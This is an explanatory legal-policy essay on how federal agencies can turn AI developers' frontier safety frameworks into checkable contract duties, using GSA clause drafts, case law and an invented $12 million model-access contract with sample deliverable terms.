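# Writing frontier safety framework duties into federal contracts as checkable deliverables

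## Frontier safety frameworks and how a federal contract binds a supplier

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for identifying, measuring and containing severe risks from its most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or acting against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot easily stop. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The documents differ a good deal in detail, but they share four parts.

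In risk identification, the developer lists the harms it will look for and describes how a model could cause each one. It then sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which something has to change. For cyberattacks, a threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help, and the developer tests how close a new model comes. Safeguards lower the risk once a model nears or passes a threshold. They include filters that block misuse and tighter protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it). The governance part covers who inside the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who can hold back a release, and who receives the test results.

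Developers wrote these policies voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Neither the policies nor the commitments carried penalties, and several signatories missed the publication deadline.

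State legislatures have since started to require the largest developers to publish their frameworks. The law firm Mintz, in *AI* (2026), describes S.B. 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026 and the governor said he would sign. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, update it every year and undergo an annual independent audit. California and New York passed related laws in 2025. Only the state attorney general could enforce the Illinois bill, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. A federal agency that has paid for a model whose developer ignores its own framework would therefore have to rely on its contract for a remedy.

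### The working parts of a federal contract

The contracting officer is the federal official with authority to sign, administer and terminate a contract. Agency engineers and program managers can advise, but they cannot change the terms, and a supplier that relies on their word does so at its own risk. Contracting officers follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. A purchase usually begins with a solicitation, a document in which the agency describes what it wants to buy and on what terms, and invites offers.

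The statement of work is the part of the contract that describes the job. A performance work statement is a statement of work that sets measurable results and leaves the method to the contractor. For example, it might require a service to answer 99 percent of queries within five seconds, where an older style of drafting would have specified the number of server sites. A deliverable is an item or document the contractor must hand over by a stated date in a stated form.

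Inspection is the government's examination or testing of a deliverable to see whether it conforms to the contract. The contract may set an acceptance criterion, a test that decides whether the deliverable conforms. Acceptance is an authorized official's acknowledgment that the deliverable conforms, and payment usually depends on it. Breach is a failure, without legal excuse, to do something the contract requires.

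To find a breach, a contracting officer must compare a duty written in the contract with a record of what the contractor did. A policy on the contractor's website creates no such duty unless the text of the contract incorporates it.

### Why a framework makes a poor contract term

A fairly typical framework sentence, invented here for illustration, is "Before deployment we will apply safeguards appropriate to the model's level of risk." This works well enough inside the company. The people who wrote it know which safeguards they had in mind and work near the people who ran the tests, and somebody senior settles any disagreement about what "appropriate" means. The developer writes the rule, interprets it, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has complied.

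A contracting officer has none of that context. The officer cannot tell whether "deployment" means the public launch or the day the agency's staff first log in, who judges what is appropriate and by what standard, or which document would show that the safeguards were in place on the day. If the developer answers these questions itself, the agency has only a promise that the developer will do what it thinks best. The developer can also revise its framework without anyone's consent, whereas a contract term stays the same until the parties modify it.

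Agencies' limited expertise widens the gap. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) points out that agency acquisition teams generally cannot assess a cutting-edge model's cyber capabilities from scratch because they lack the test environments, technical staff and access to classified threat information. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found the same problem when it studied cybersecurity purchasing rules as a model for AI. Because audits cost money, CSET recommended matching the depth of verification to the system's risk and using third-party auditors to fill gaps in the federal workforce, with the government keeping final approval.

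Developers have good reasons for some of the looseness in their frameworks. Methods for testing models are still new, and a company that learns in March that its January test measured the wrong thing should be able to replace it. A contract that froze the January test would keep a bad test in use. The drafter therefore has to choose which parts of a framework to fix in the contract and which to leave to the developer's judgment. A clause reading "the contractor shall comply with its frontier safety framework" does not separate the two.

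### What federal policy asks of suppliers in December 2026

No federal clause on the public record in December 2026 requires a supplier to have a frontier safety framework, or to follow the one it has. The AI clauses and guidance that agencies use mostly cover other subjects. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the General Services Administration's new clause on large language models as a set of duties covering government data, subcontractors, cybersecurity reporting and system performance. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04 concerns "unbiased" AI, as does the Defense Department guidance reported in Lyskawa's *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (2026).

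That finding has two limits. First, agencies negotiate some deals with frontier developers one at a time and do not publish the terms. Second, the year-end defense bill could carry AI contracting terms, so a drafter should read the final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to put chip export controls in that bill.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the federal document that sounds closest to a framework duty (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). In section 3, Trump instructed several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. The same agencies had 60 days to design a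 voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order's framework is a government procedure for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, not a developer's own safety policy. A developer could take part in the procedure without promising the government anything about its thresholds or safeguards.

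The White House framework for testing AI models is also hard to write into a contract, because the public cannot read it. An official told reporters in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. That may be right about the pressure on developers, but a contracting officer at a civilian agency cannot hold a supplier to a document that neither of them may be able to cite.

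The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came next, on September 29. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers:

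- internal controls that track what models can do, both in training and after release, with cyber, biological and chemical dangers named as examples, and that keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The signatories went no further on legal force than to allow that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time.

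The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contains most of the Accord's wording, which illustrates the drafting problem. The companies promise "robust internal controls" and checks on whether these are "operating as intended." Presumably each company decides what is intended, so a company could pass by setting modest goals. None of the four layers sets a date or a threshold, or requires a report to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Still, parts of the Accord could be turned into contract terms fairly easily. For example, an agency can require a copy of an external auditor's report by a certain day and check whether it was delivered.

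Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had asked for much stricter terms in a May 11 letter to Trump. Its president, Brad Carson, recommended making federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and a "greenlight" for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, would help write the evaluation methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would apply the review to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous twelve months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliates would be counted together so that developers could not avoid review by restructuring. The review would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks as well as cyber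 capabilities. Godoy reported for Reuters, in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, that companies that fail the review would lose access to government contracts.

The order Trump signed three weeks later did not include the contract condition. The condition also differed from a framework duty. It called for a review before release, but Carson does not say in the letter what should happen under an existing contract when the developer changes its model, or when a safeguard that worked in testing later stops working. He does recommend incident reporting as well as the review, because serious security failures can happen whether or not a developer has released the model.

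### How purchasing can turn a voluntary framework into a condition

Tillipman thinks the compulsion will come from government purchasing, even if Trump sincerely means the disclaimer in section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409. In her view, people debating whether the order is voluntary are therefore focusing on the wrong issue. The government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. Agencies can refuse to buy without any licensing power, and the big developers all want more federal business.

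She sees three routes. Congress can legislate through procurement, as it did with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to keep a separate federal product line. The executive branch can also act alone, through executive orders that become budget-office memoranda and then contract clauses, as the Energy Department did with the "unbiased AI" principles. Under its clause, compliance is material to eligibility for award and payment (it matters enough to affect those decisions), noncompliance may end the contract, and the same terms apply to subcontractors at every tier. The third route is informal. An agency can include participation in the government's evaluation process in a single solicitation, with no statute or regulation behind it, or a prime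 contractor can require it of its own suppliers.

Bills in Congress would impose duties on AI companies by statute, but none is law. S. 5601 would apply only to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Those companies would have to report their security policies with every bid, recertify at least every 90 days and give notice within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers directly and require risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for a compulsory framework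 but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

Tillipman says that a purchasing preference, whatever route it takes, usually enters a competition as either a floor or a discriminator. A floor is a condition that a vendor must meet to win. A discriminator is optional, but a vendor that meets it gets a better technical rating or looks less risky. The condition Carson proposed is a floor, while extra credit in a solicitation for a published framework with external audits would be a discriminator. Tillipman thinks discriminators are often more powerful at first because they change what vendors do before anyone has announced a mandate, and she expects today's discriminators to become floors.

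Floors and discriminators both operate before award. If a developer wins points for promising quarterly safety tests and nobody copies the promise into the contract, the agency has paid for a promise it may be unable to enforce.

Tillipman's argument carries over only partly to frontier safety frameworks. Her best evidence is historical. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, began as budget-office guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and was later written into statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract clause, but that took more than a decade, and industry narrowed and delayed the certification. FedRAMP also had a public baseline that an assessor could check any vendor against. Tillipman's main complaint about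 the 2026 order is that its benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot see the standard. Developers' frameworks are public, but each company has its own, with its own thresholds. Agencies will probably find it easier to demand participation in a government test than compliance with half a dozen different policies, so a contracting officer who wants suppliers held to their frameworks will have to draft that requirement.

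The government has already shown how much power it has as a buyer, though in a dispute over limits a supplier had placed on it. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, after the company insisted on keeping certain contractual limits on government use of its models. When Tillipman wrote in June, a court had temporarily blocked the measures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court threw out one designation in August and that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, at the end of September. Anthropic is contesting that ruling.

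This matters for framework duties because many of them end with the developer restricting or withdrawing a model. In national security work, that conflicts with NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026. As Mintz summarizes it, no company must be able to switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system that troops rely on without the government's prior agreement. A clause requiring the developer to suspend a dangerous model would need very careful handling in that setting, so a civilian purchase is an easier place to start.

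### The invented contract

The worked example is an invented contract in which a civilian agency pays a developer $12 million for twelve months' access to a frontier model. The agency buys directly from the developer, so the company that signs the contract also runs the tests, holds the weights and wrote the framework. Both sides expect the developer to update the model twice during the year. A safety report from the start of the contract may therefore describe a version that the agency no longer uses by the end.

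The $12 million price limits what the contracting officer can ask for. It equals 2.4 percent of annual sales for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold used by both Carson and the Illinois legislature, and far less for the market leaders. No developer will redesign its safety program for that amount, but it might well agree to attach dates, names and documents to practices it already claims publicly to follow.

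## Why aspirational wording rarely supports a finding of breach

Suppose that in the seventh month of the invented contract, the developer moves the agency to a newer version of the model, and an agency engineer learns that nobody ran the cyber tests described in the developer's framework. Both sides agree on those facts, but whether the developer has breached the contract depends on the wording of the sentence about testing, and two or three words can decide it.

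### Four kinds of wording

Most sentences in a framework are of one of four kinds: a statement of aim, a duty left to the contractor's discretion, an efforts clause (a promise to try) or a duty of result. A drafter could put the testing practice in any of these forms. All four versions here are invented:

- Aim: "The contractor aims to test each new version for dangerous cyber capabilities before release."
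- Discretion: "The contractor will test new versions for dangerous cyber capabilities as appropriate."
- Efforts: "The contractor will use reasonable efforts to test each new version for dangerous cyber capabilities before release."
- Result: "The contractor shall test each new version for dangerous cyber capabilities before agency staff can use it."

The statement of aim gives the government almost no basis for claiming breach. Before it could argue about the tests, it would have to prove that the sentence was a promise. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that federal courts often cite, terms are certain enough to enforce if they provide "a basis for determining the existence of a breach." A company that aimed to test but ran out of time has not contradicted its statement. The rest of the contract stands, so the agency still has to pay for its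 access. If the company had already decided to drop the tests when it signed, the government might have a claim for misrepresentation, but it would need evidence of what the company's managers were thinking at the time.

A promise to run tests "as appropriate" imposes some duty, but the developer decides what it requires. Under American law, every contract includes a duty of good faith, so the developer cannot use its discretion dishonestly or refuse to consider whether tests are needed. The government would have to prove that the developer did one of those things by finding out who skipped the tests and why, mostly from the developer's own email. If the release manager wrote that the last version scored low and the new one was a minor update, the developer has probably complied, even if most experts would have run the tests. The agency could argue that "appropriate" means whatever a competent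 developer would do, and courts do sometimes use trade custom to interpret such words, but frontier AI has few settled customs.

Efforts clauses have more force than their reputation suggests. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised to use its best efforts to keep sales high. It then slashed advertising and closed distribution centers, and sales collapsed. A federal appeals court in New York found a breach, holding that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself for the brand but could not disregard sales volume. A developer that promised reasonable efforts to test and then never scheduled a test would be in a similar position.

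The harder case is a developer that ran two of its usual five tests because its security staff were dealing with a break-in. The government would have to prove what a reasonable developer in that position would have done, and that this one did less. Both sides would hire experts. The government might also lose on causation. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a case about a failed pipeline merger, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" required the company to take all reasonable steps. Williams still lost, because the court accepted that Energy Transfer's inaction had not materially contributed to the deal's failure.

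Lawyers who negotiate mergers often rank these phrases, with "best efforts" at the top, "reasonable efforts" lower down and "commercially reasonable efforts" near the bottom. Judges have mostly not followed the ranking, and Delaware's Court of Chancery observed in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) that the case law gives it little support. Federal contracts are subject to federal law, so none of these rulings binds a court hearing the agency's dispute. Still, a drafter would probably gain little by replacing "reasonable" with "best."

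Under the duty of result, the government needs to show only when agency staff could first use the new version and that no test took place before then. The developer's reasons matter only if it has a legal excuse. Having less to prove helps the government because it carries the burden of proof when it terminates a contract for default.

### Who loses when a term is ambiguous

When a contract term has two reasonable readings, courts prefer the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. In federal contracts, that party is usually the government. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), where a standard government clause made a construction contractor responsible for damage from its own "fault or negligence." The government wanted the contractor to cover all the losses from an accident that both had helped to cause. Because the government had written the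 clause, the Court read it against the government, and the contractor had to pay only for its own share of the fault.

The rule has an exception for obvious ambiguities. A bidder has to ask about them before signing, and one that doesn't cannot rely on its own favorable reading later. "Safeguards appropriate to the model's level of risk" is probably vague enough to count as obviously ambiguous. But a contracting officer who relies on this exception is relying on winning a lawsuit, and clarifying the wording would cost less.

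If the contract incorporates the developer's own framework word for word, the agency can argue that the developer is the drafter and that any ambiguity should be read against it. That argument might work, but it would not help much with "as appropriate," because that phrase is clear about who decides and a court has no stricter reading to choose. The rule also has less force where both sides negotiated the wording, such as when the agency's lawyers edited the developer's text.

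### What twelve frameworks commit their developers to

The most detailed count of soft wording in frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives a score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion and quotes the text behind it.

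Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score only 54 percent if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion.

The 54 percent figure is useful in a negotiation because when a developer calls a commitment impractical, the agency can sometimes point to a competitor that has already made it publicly. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest for governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. Governance commitments, such as those on who decides and who audits, are also among the easiest for an outsider to check. For risk analysis, the best practices reached only 39 percent, so an agency that wants terms on how a company measures danger has less existing text to copy.

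The findings on discretion are the most relevant to breach. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They often left unclear who had the final say, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. Companies also tended to promise that they would be "developing" protective measures without specifying them in advance. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and no company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

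Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this discretion may be sensible, but they conclude that frameworks currently do more to help a company improve its own risk management than to help outsiders hold it to account. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

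The study scores documents, so a company could do well by publishing a well-written policy it ignores, or badly because its policy is vague even though its engineers are careful. The scores involve judgment and reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The 18 percent figure does not measure how much of a framework a court would enforce, because a company could lose points for leaving out a topic, such as how it looks for previously unknown risks, while wording the rest precisely. The scores also date from 2025, so a drafter should work from the version of the framework in force.

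### What happened when researchers tried to check the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In a second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the 16 companies had disclosed about their conduct to find out whether they had kept these commitments.

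They could not score the commitments as written, because the text did not say what would be enough to fulfill them. So they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, staying close to the original words. For example, the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, became four questions, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found sufficient evidence.

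The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

Those eleven zeros meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not show that the companies broke their promises. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how. Some signatories also do little model development, so a commitment about unreleased model weights hardly fits their business. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments state the specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that governments tailor commitments to the companies that sign them.

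A contracting officer can do better than Wang and colleagues did, because the contract can require the developer to hand over evidence it would never publish. But the drafter has to ask for that evidence before signing. Otherwise the officer has to invent a standard after the event, as Wang and colleagues did, and the developer can fairly object that it never agreed to one.

### The GSA clause as a specimen

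The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, issued the final version of its clause on large language models on September 28, 2026. The clause contains no framework duty, but it is a useful example because it has soft and hard duties side by side, and readers can trace how the wording changed from the two earlier drafts GSA released in March and June.

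| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and neutrality | "commercial efforts to ensure" the system follows the "unbiased AI principles" | "ensure" that it follows them | "reasonable efforts" to build the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | contractor "responsible for" each provider's adherence to the clause | "due diligence" over model developers, operators, integrators and service providers | "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on subcontractors |
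| A change that weakens safety | notice within 7 days of identifying it | notice within 7 days of identifying it, with some leeway in emergencies | notice within 7 days |
| A security incident | notice within 72 hours of discovery | notice within 72 hours, including for incidents at third parties | notice within 72 hours of discovery, if the incident involves a model used in the contract and may affect government data |

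The accuracy duty moved from an efforts clause to a duty of result and back again. GSA's March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts." The June draft dropped those words. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) warned contractors that they could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to a model provider's commercial practices. Their warning fairly describes what contractors lose when a duty of result replaces an efforts clause.

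Even so, the June wording would have been difficult to enforce. It required the contractor to ensure that the system was "truthful" but set no acceptable error rate and no agreed test. Every large language model sometimes produces false statements, so on a literal reading every contractor would have been in breach on the first day. A court would presumably have looked for a milder reading, and the rule that ambiguous terms are interpreted against the drafter would have favored the contractor's. Strict verbs like "shall" and "ensure" do not help a contracting officer who has no standard for measuring performance.

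In September GSA went back to an efforts clause. Mondaq (2026) says the change replaced the entire framework of principles with a single obligation. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, welcomed the revision and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been "both technically and contractually." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, also preferred the final text but worried that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "reasonable efforts" broadly. His concern is reasonable, because even if a vague duty is hard to enforce in court, an official can use it to pressure a supplier that wants its contract renewed, and the supplier may give way without anyone proving a breach. Contractors therefore have their own reasons to want precise terms.

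The final accuracy sentence also contains a small drafting error. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes it in full. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model in certain ways "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." Grammatically, the contractor must acknowledge uncertainty. In the March draft the subject of those words was the AI system, which makes more sense, and GSA seems to have kept them when it rewrote the first half of the sentence. It is now unclear whether a contractor is in breach whenever its model sounds too confident, or only if the contractor also failed to make reasonable efforts. A contractor could reasonably choose the second reading, and because GSA drafted the sentence, the ambiguity may be interpreted against it.

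Another sentence in the final clause places a duty on the model instead of the contractor. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, "the LLM shall provide" the government with commercially reasonable means of human oversight. A model cannot owe a duty under a contract, so the sentence names no one who could breach it. A careful drafter would have written "the contractor shall ensure that the LLM provides," and a judge would almost certainly read the sentence that way.

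The supplier duty changed in a different way. In March the contractor was responsible for whatever its AI providers did. This was a duty of result, and a harsh one, since a company reselling a model has little control over the developer. The final text replaced June's "due diligence" with "best efforts", which may not be the stricter standard Will presents it as. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the duty as exercising best efforts to conduct due diligence. Read literally, a promise to try hard to investigate a supplier could be weaker than a promise to investigate it.

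The accompanying record makes this duty checkable. According to Wiley, the contractor must show compliance through the terms it passes down to subcontractors, attestations from those subcontractors and documentation of its own due diligence. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that existing audit, certification and federal cloud-security materials can serve as evidence. An officer who asks for the file and receives nothing has a strong case, much as the sellers of Ballantine did. Breach would be harder to prove from a thin file, because the clause, at least as these accounts describe it, sets no minimum number of checks.

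The notice duties are the easiest for an officer to enforce. For a security incident, the officer needs to know when the contractor discovered it and when the notice arrived, and the contractor's effort is irrelevant. A second 72-hour duty, to report a material violation of the clause itself, runs from the contractor's "actual knowledge," as MeriTalk reports. This duty is weaker because the company can argue about whether a violation was "material," and a company that does not look for violations will rarely have actual knowledge of one. To close that gap, an officer could add a scheduled check, such as a signed monthly statement that a named employee has reviewed compliance.

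The seven-day notice comes closest to a framework duty. It requires the contractor to tell the government about a material change that decreases the model's safety guardrails, which the agency in the invented contract would want to know when the developer updates the model. But an officer would struggle to prove a violation without a list of the guardrails in place at the start. Attaching that list to the contract at signing would give the officer a simple way to check whether a later change had weakened them.

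GSA barely changed the numbers across these revisions. It kept the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines but rewrote the accuracy standard twice and narrowed which incidents count, perhaps because suppliers object much more to guaranteeing how a model will behave than to meeting a deadline. Familiarity may also have helped, since defense contractors have had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours for about a decade. Either way, an agency negotiating framework duties will probably meet less resistance over dates and documents than over promises about outcomes.

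The final clause also lets the government suspend its use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. An agency with a safety concern therefore does not have to prove a breach before it stops using the system. But getting money back or terminating the contract for default still depends on how the duties are worded.

### A five-part test for a sentence

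A drafter can test any framework sentence by asking five questions of it:

1. Who has the duty?
2. What must they do?
3. On what date, or after what trigger (the result or event that sets the duty in motion), must they do it?
4. To what measure?
5. What record will show that they did it?

The incident notice duty in the GSA clause passes. The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and the dated notice is the record, though the officer may need the contractor's logs to establish when it discovered the incident. The accuracy duty passes only on the first two questions. It has no deadline, its only standard is "reasonable," and no particular document would settle whether the contractor had complied.

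Frameworks tend to fail on the later questions. The table turns five expressions that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks, and one practice, measuring risk against competitors, into terms for the $12 million contract. These terms and their numbers are invented. The terms assume the contract has an attachment listing nine safeguards, a cyber test of 40 tasks and a set of 500 requests for harmful help.

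| Wording in the frameworks | What the officer could not settle | Invented rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "severe" harm, as a threshold | How bad is severe, and who measures it? | At least 10 days before agency staff can use a new version, the contractor shall run the 40-task cyber test and deliver the score and logs. A score of 12 or more crosses the threshold. |
| "may consider" pausing | Did the company have to do anything? | If a version already in use scores 12 or more, the contractor shall block agency access to it within 48 hours and deliver the access log. |
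| safeguards "as appropriate" | Which safeguards, and who decides? | Before agency staff first use a version, the contractor shall switch on all nine listed safeguards and deliver a settings file that shows each one active. |
| "acceptable" risk | Acceptable to whom? | In the first week of each quarter, the contractor shall run the 500 harmful requests on the agency's version, block at least 475, and deliver the results within 5 days. |
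| "developing" protective measures | When must they be ready, and what must they do? | By day 60, the contractor shall monitor every agency account for misuse, raise an alert within 15 minutes of a staged attempt, and deliver the alert record. |
| Risk measured relative to competitors | Can a rival's release lower the standard? | Whatever other companies release, the contractor shall keep the nine safeguards active for at least 99 percent of each month and deliver the log by the fifth day of the next month. |

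The rewrites are narrower than the originals. When a framework mentions pausing, it usually means the company would stop developing or releasing a model altogether. An agency paying $12 million will not get that promise, so the rewrite covers only the agency's own access. The developer complies if it blocks the agency's access, even if it keeps serving everyone else.

A precise threshold also replaces the agency's actual concern with a proxy. The agency worries that someone could use a model to break into a hospital or a power company. If the threshold is 12 tasks out of 40, a model that completes 11 falls below it but might still help with such an attack. The word "severe" covered that case, at least on paper.

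It therefore makes sense to keep a few efforts clauses for things nobody can list in advance, and to give each a minimum the officer can check. In the invented contract, one such clause might read: "Before each new version reaches agency staff, the contractor shall use reasonable efforts to find dangerous capabilities that the listed tests miss, including at least 80 hours of testing by an outside firm, and shall deliver the firm's report." If the report never arrives or shows only 30 hours of work, the officer can find a breach without calling an expert. Without the words "including at least," the developer could argue that 80 hours of outside testing was all it had promised.

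## Choosing where each duty sits in the contract and which framework version binds

The invented contract requires the developer to run a 40-task cyber test on each new version of the model. A drafter could put that duty in any of five places in the contract, and the contracting officer's powers differ in each. The wording in the table is also invented.

| Place | How the cyber test might appear | What the contracting officer can do |
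|---|---|---|
| Condition of eligibility | "Each offeror must deliver a score on the 40-task test for the model it offers." | Reject an offer that lacks the score |
| Evaluation factor | "The agency will give a higher rating to an offeror that proposes additional cyber tests." | Prefer one offer over another |
| Contract clause | "The contractor shall not replace the model before running the test." | Enforce the rule throughout the contract |
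| Line in the performance work statement | "Each version supplied shall score below 12 on the test." | Reject the version and require a correction |
| Scheduled deliverable | "Score and logs, due 10 days before agency staff can use a new version." | Refuse a missing or defective item, and withhold its price if it has one |

A condition of eligibility gives the agency strong leverage because the developer has not yet won the work, but it does little if nobody checks the developer's claims. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), the CSET study of cybersecurity purchasing, describes how the Defense Department at first let suppliers certify their own security. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed on-site checks before award, but after suppliers and agencies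 objected, it cut the number of planned audits from 221,286 to 78,085. An agency buying a frontier model has only a handful of possible bidders, so a demanding condition could leave it with none. Conditions work best for facts an officer can confirm quickly, such as whether the developer has published a framework.

An evaluation factor suits duties that the agency does not know how to specify. Offerors can propose their own tests and deadlines, and the agency can pay more for better ones, as long as the contracting officer copies the winning offeror's promises into the contract. An evaluation factor does not help when the agency buys from a single developer without competition.

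A clause suits rules that govern the other duties, such as which version of the framework counts and who may change it. An agency that wants to use the same clause in many contracts generally has to publish it for comment first, as GSA did with its AI clause. A line in the performance work statement suits a property of the service itself, because the officer can treat a version without that property as nonconforming. A scheduled deliverable suits evidence and is the easiest of the five to check, though a contractor can deliver a well-written report on time without having met the duty it describes.

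Placement can also decide which text prevails in a conflict. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, describes the ranking in GSA's standard commercial terms. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, the supplier's own license terms rank below it, and other attachments rank lower still. A license term that lets the developer change its safety practices at any time could therefore override a safety duty in an attachment. In its June draft, GSA avoided this by making its AI clause part of the schedule. The drafter of the invented contract could do the same with one sentence: "Attachments 1 and 2 form part of the schedule and prevail over the contractor's commercial terms."

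### Whole document, selected duties or bare existence

Before choosing how to incorporate a framework, the drafter should check which document to use, because a developer may have two. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but the current voluntary policy no longer mentions cyber operations, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organization. An agency worried about cyberattacks could easily incorporate the better-known voluntary policy, which doesn't cover them.

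The quickest method is to incorporate the whole framework into the contract by reference. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit, which hears most federal contract appeals, held that a contract must identify the outside document precisely and make clear that it becomes part of the contract. A title, version number and date should be enough to identify the framework, with a copy attached in case the developer changes the one on its website.

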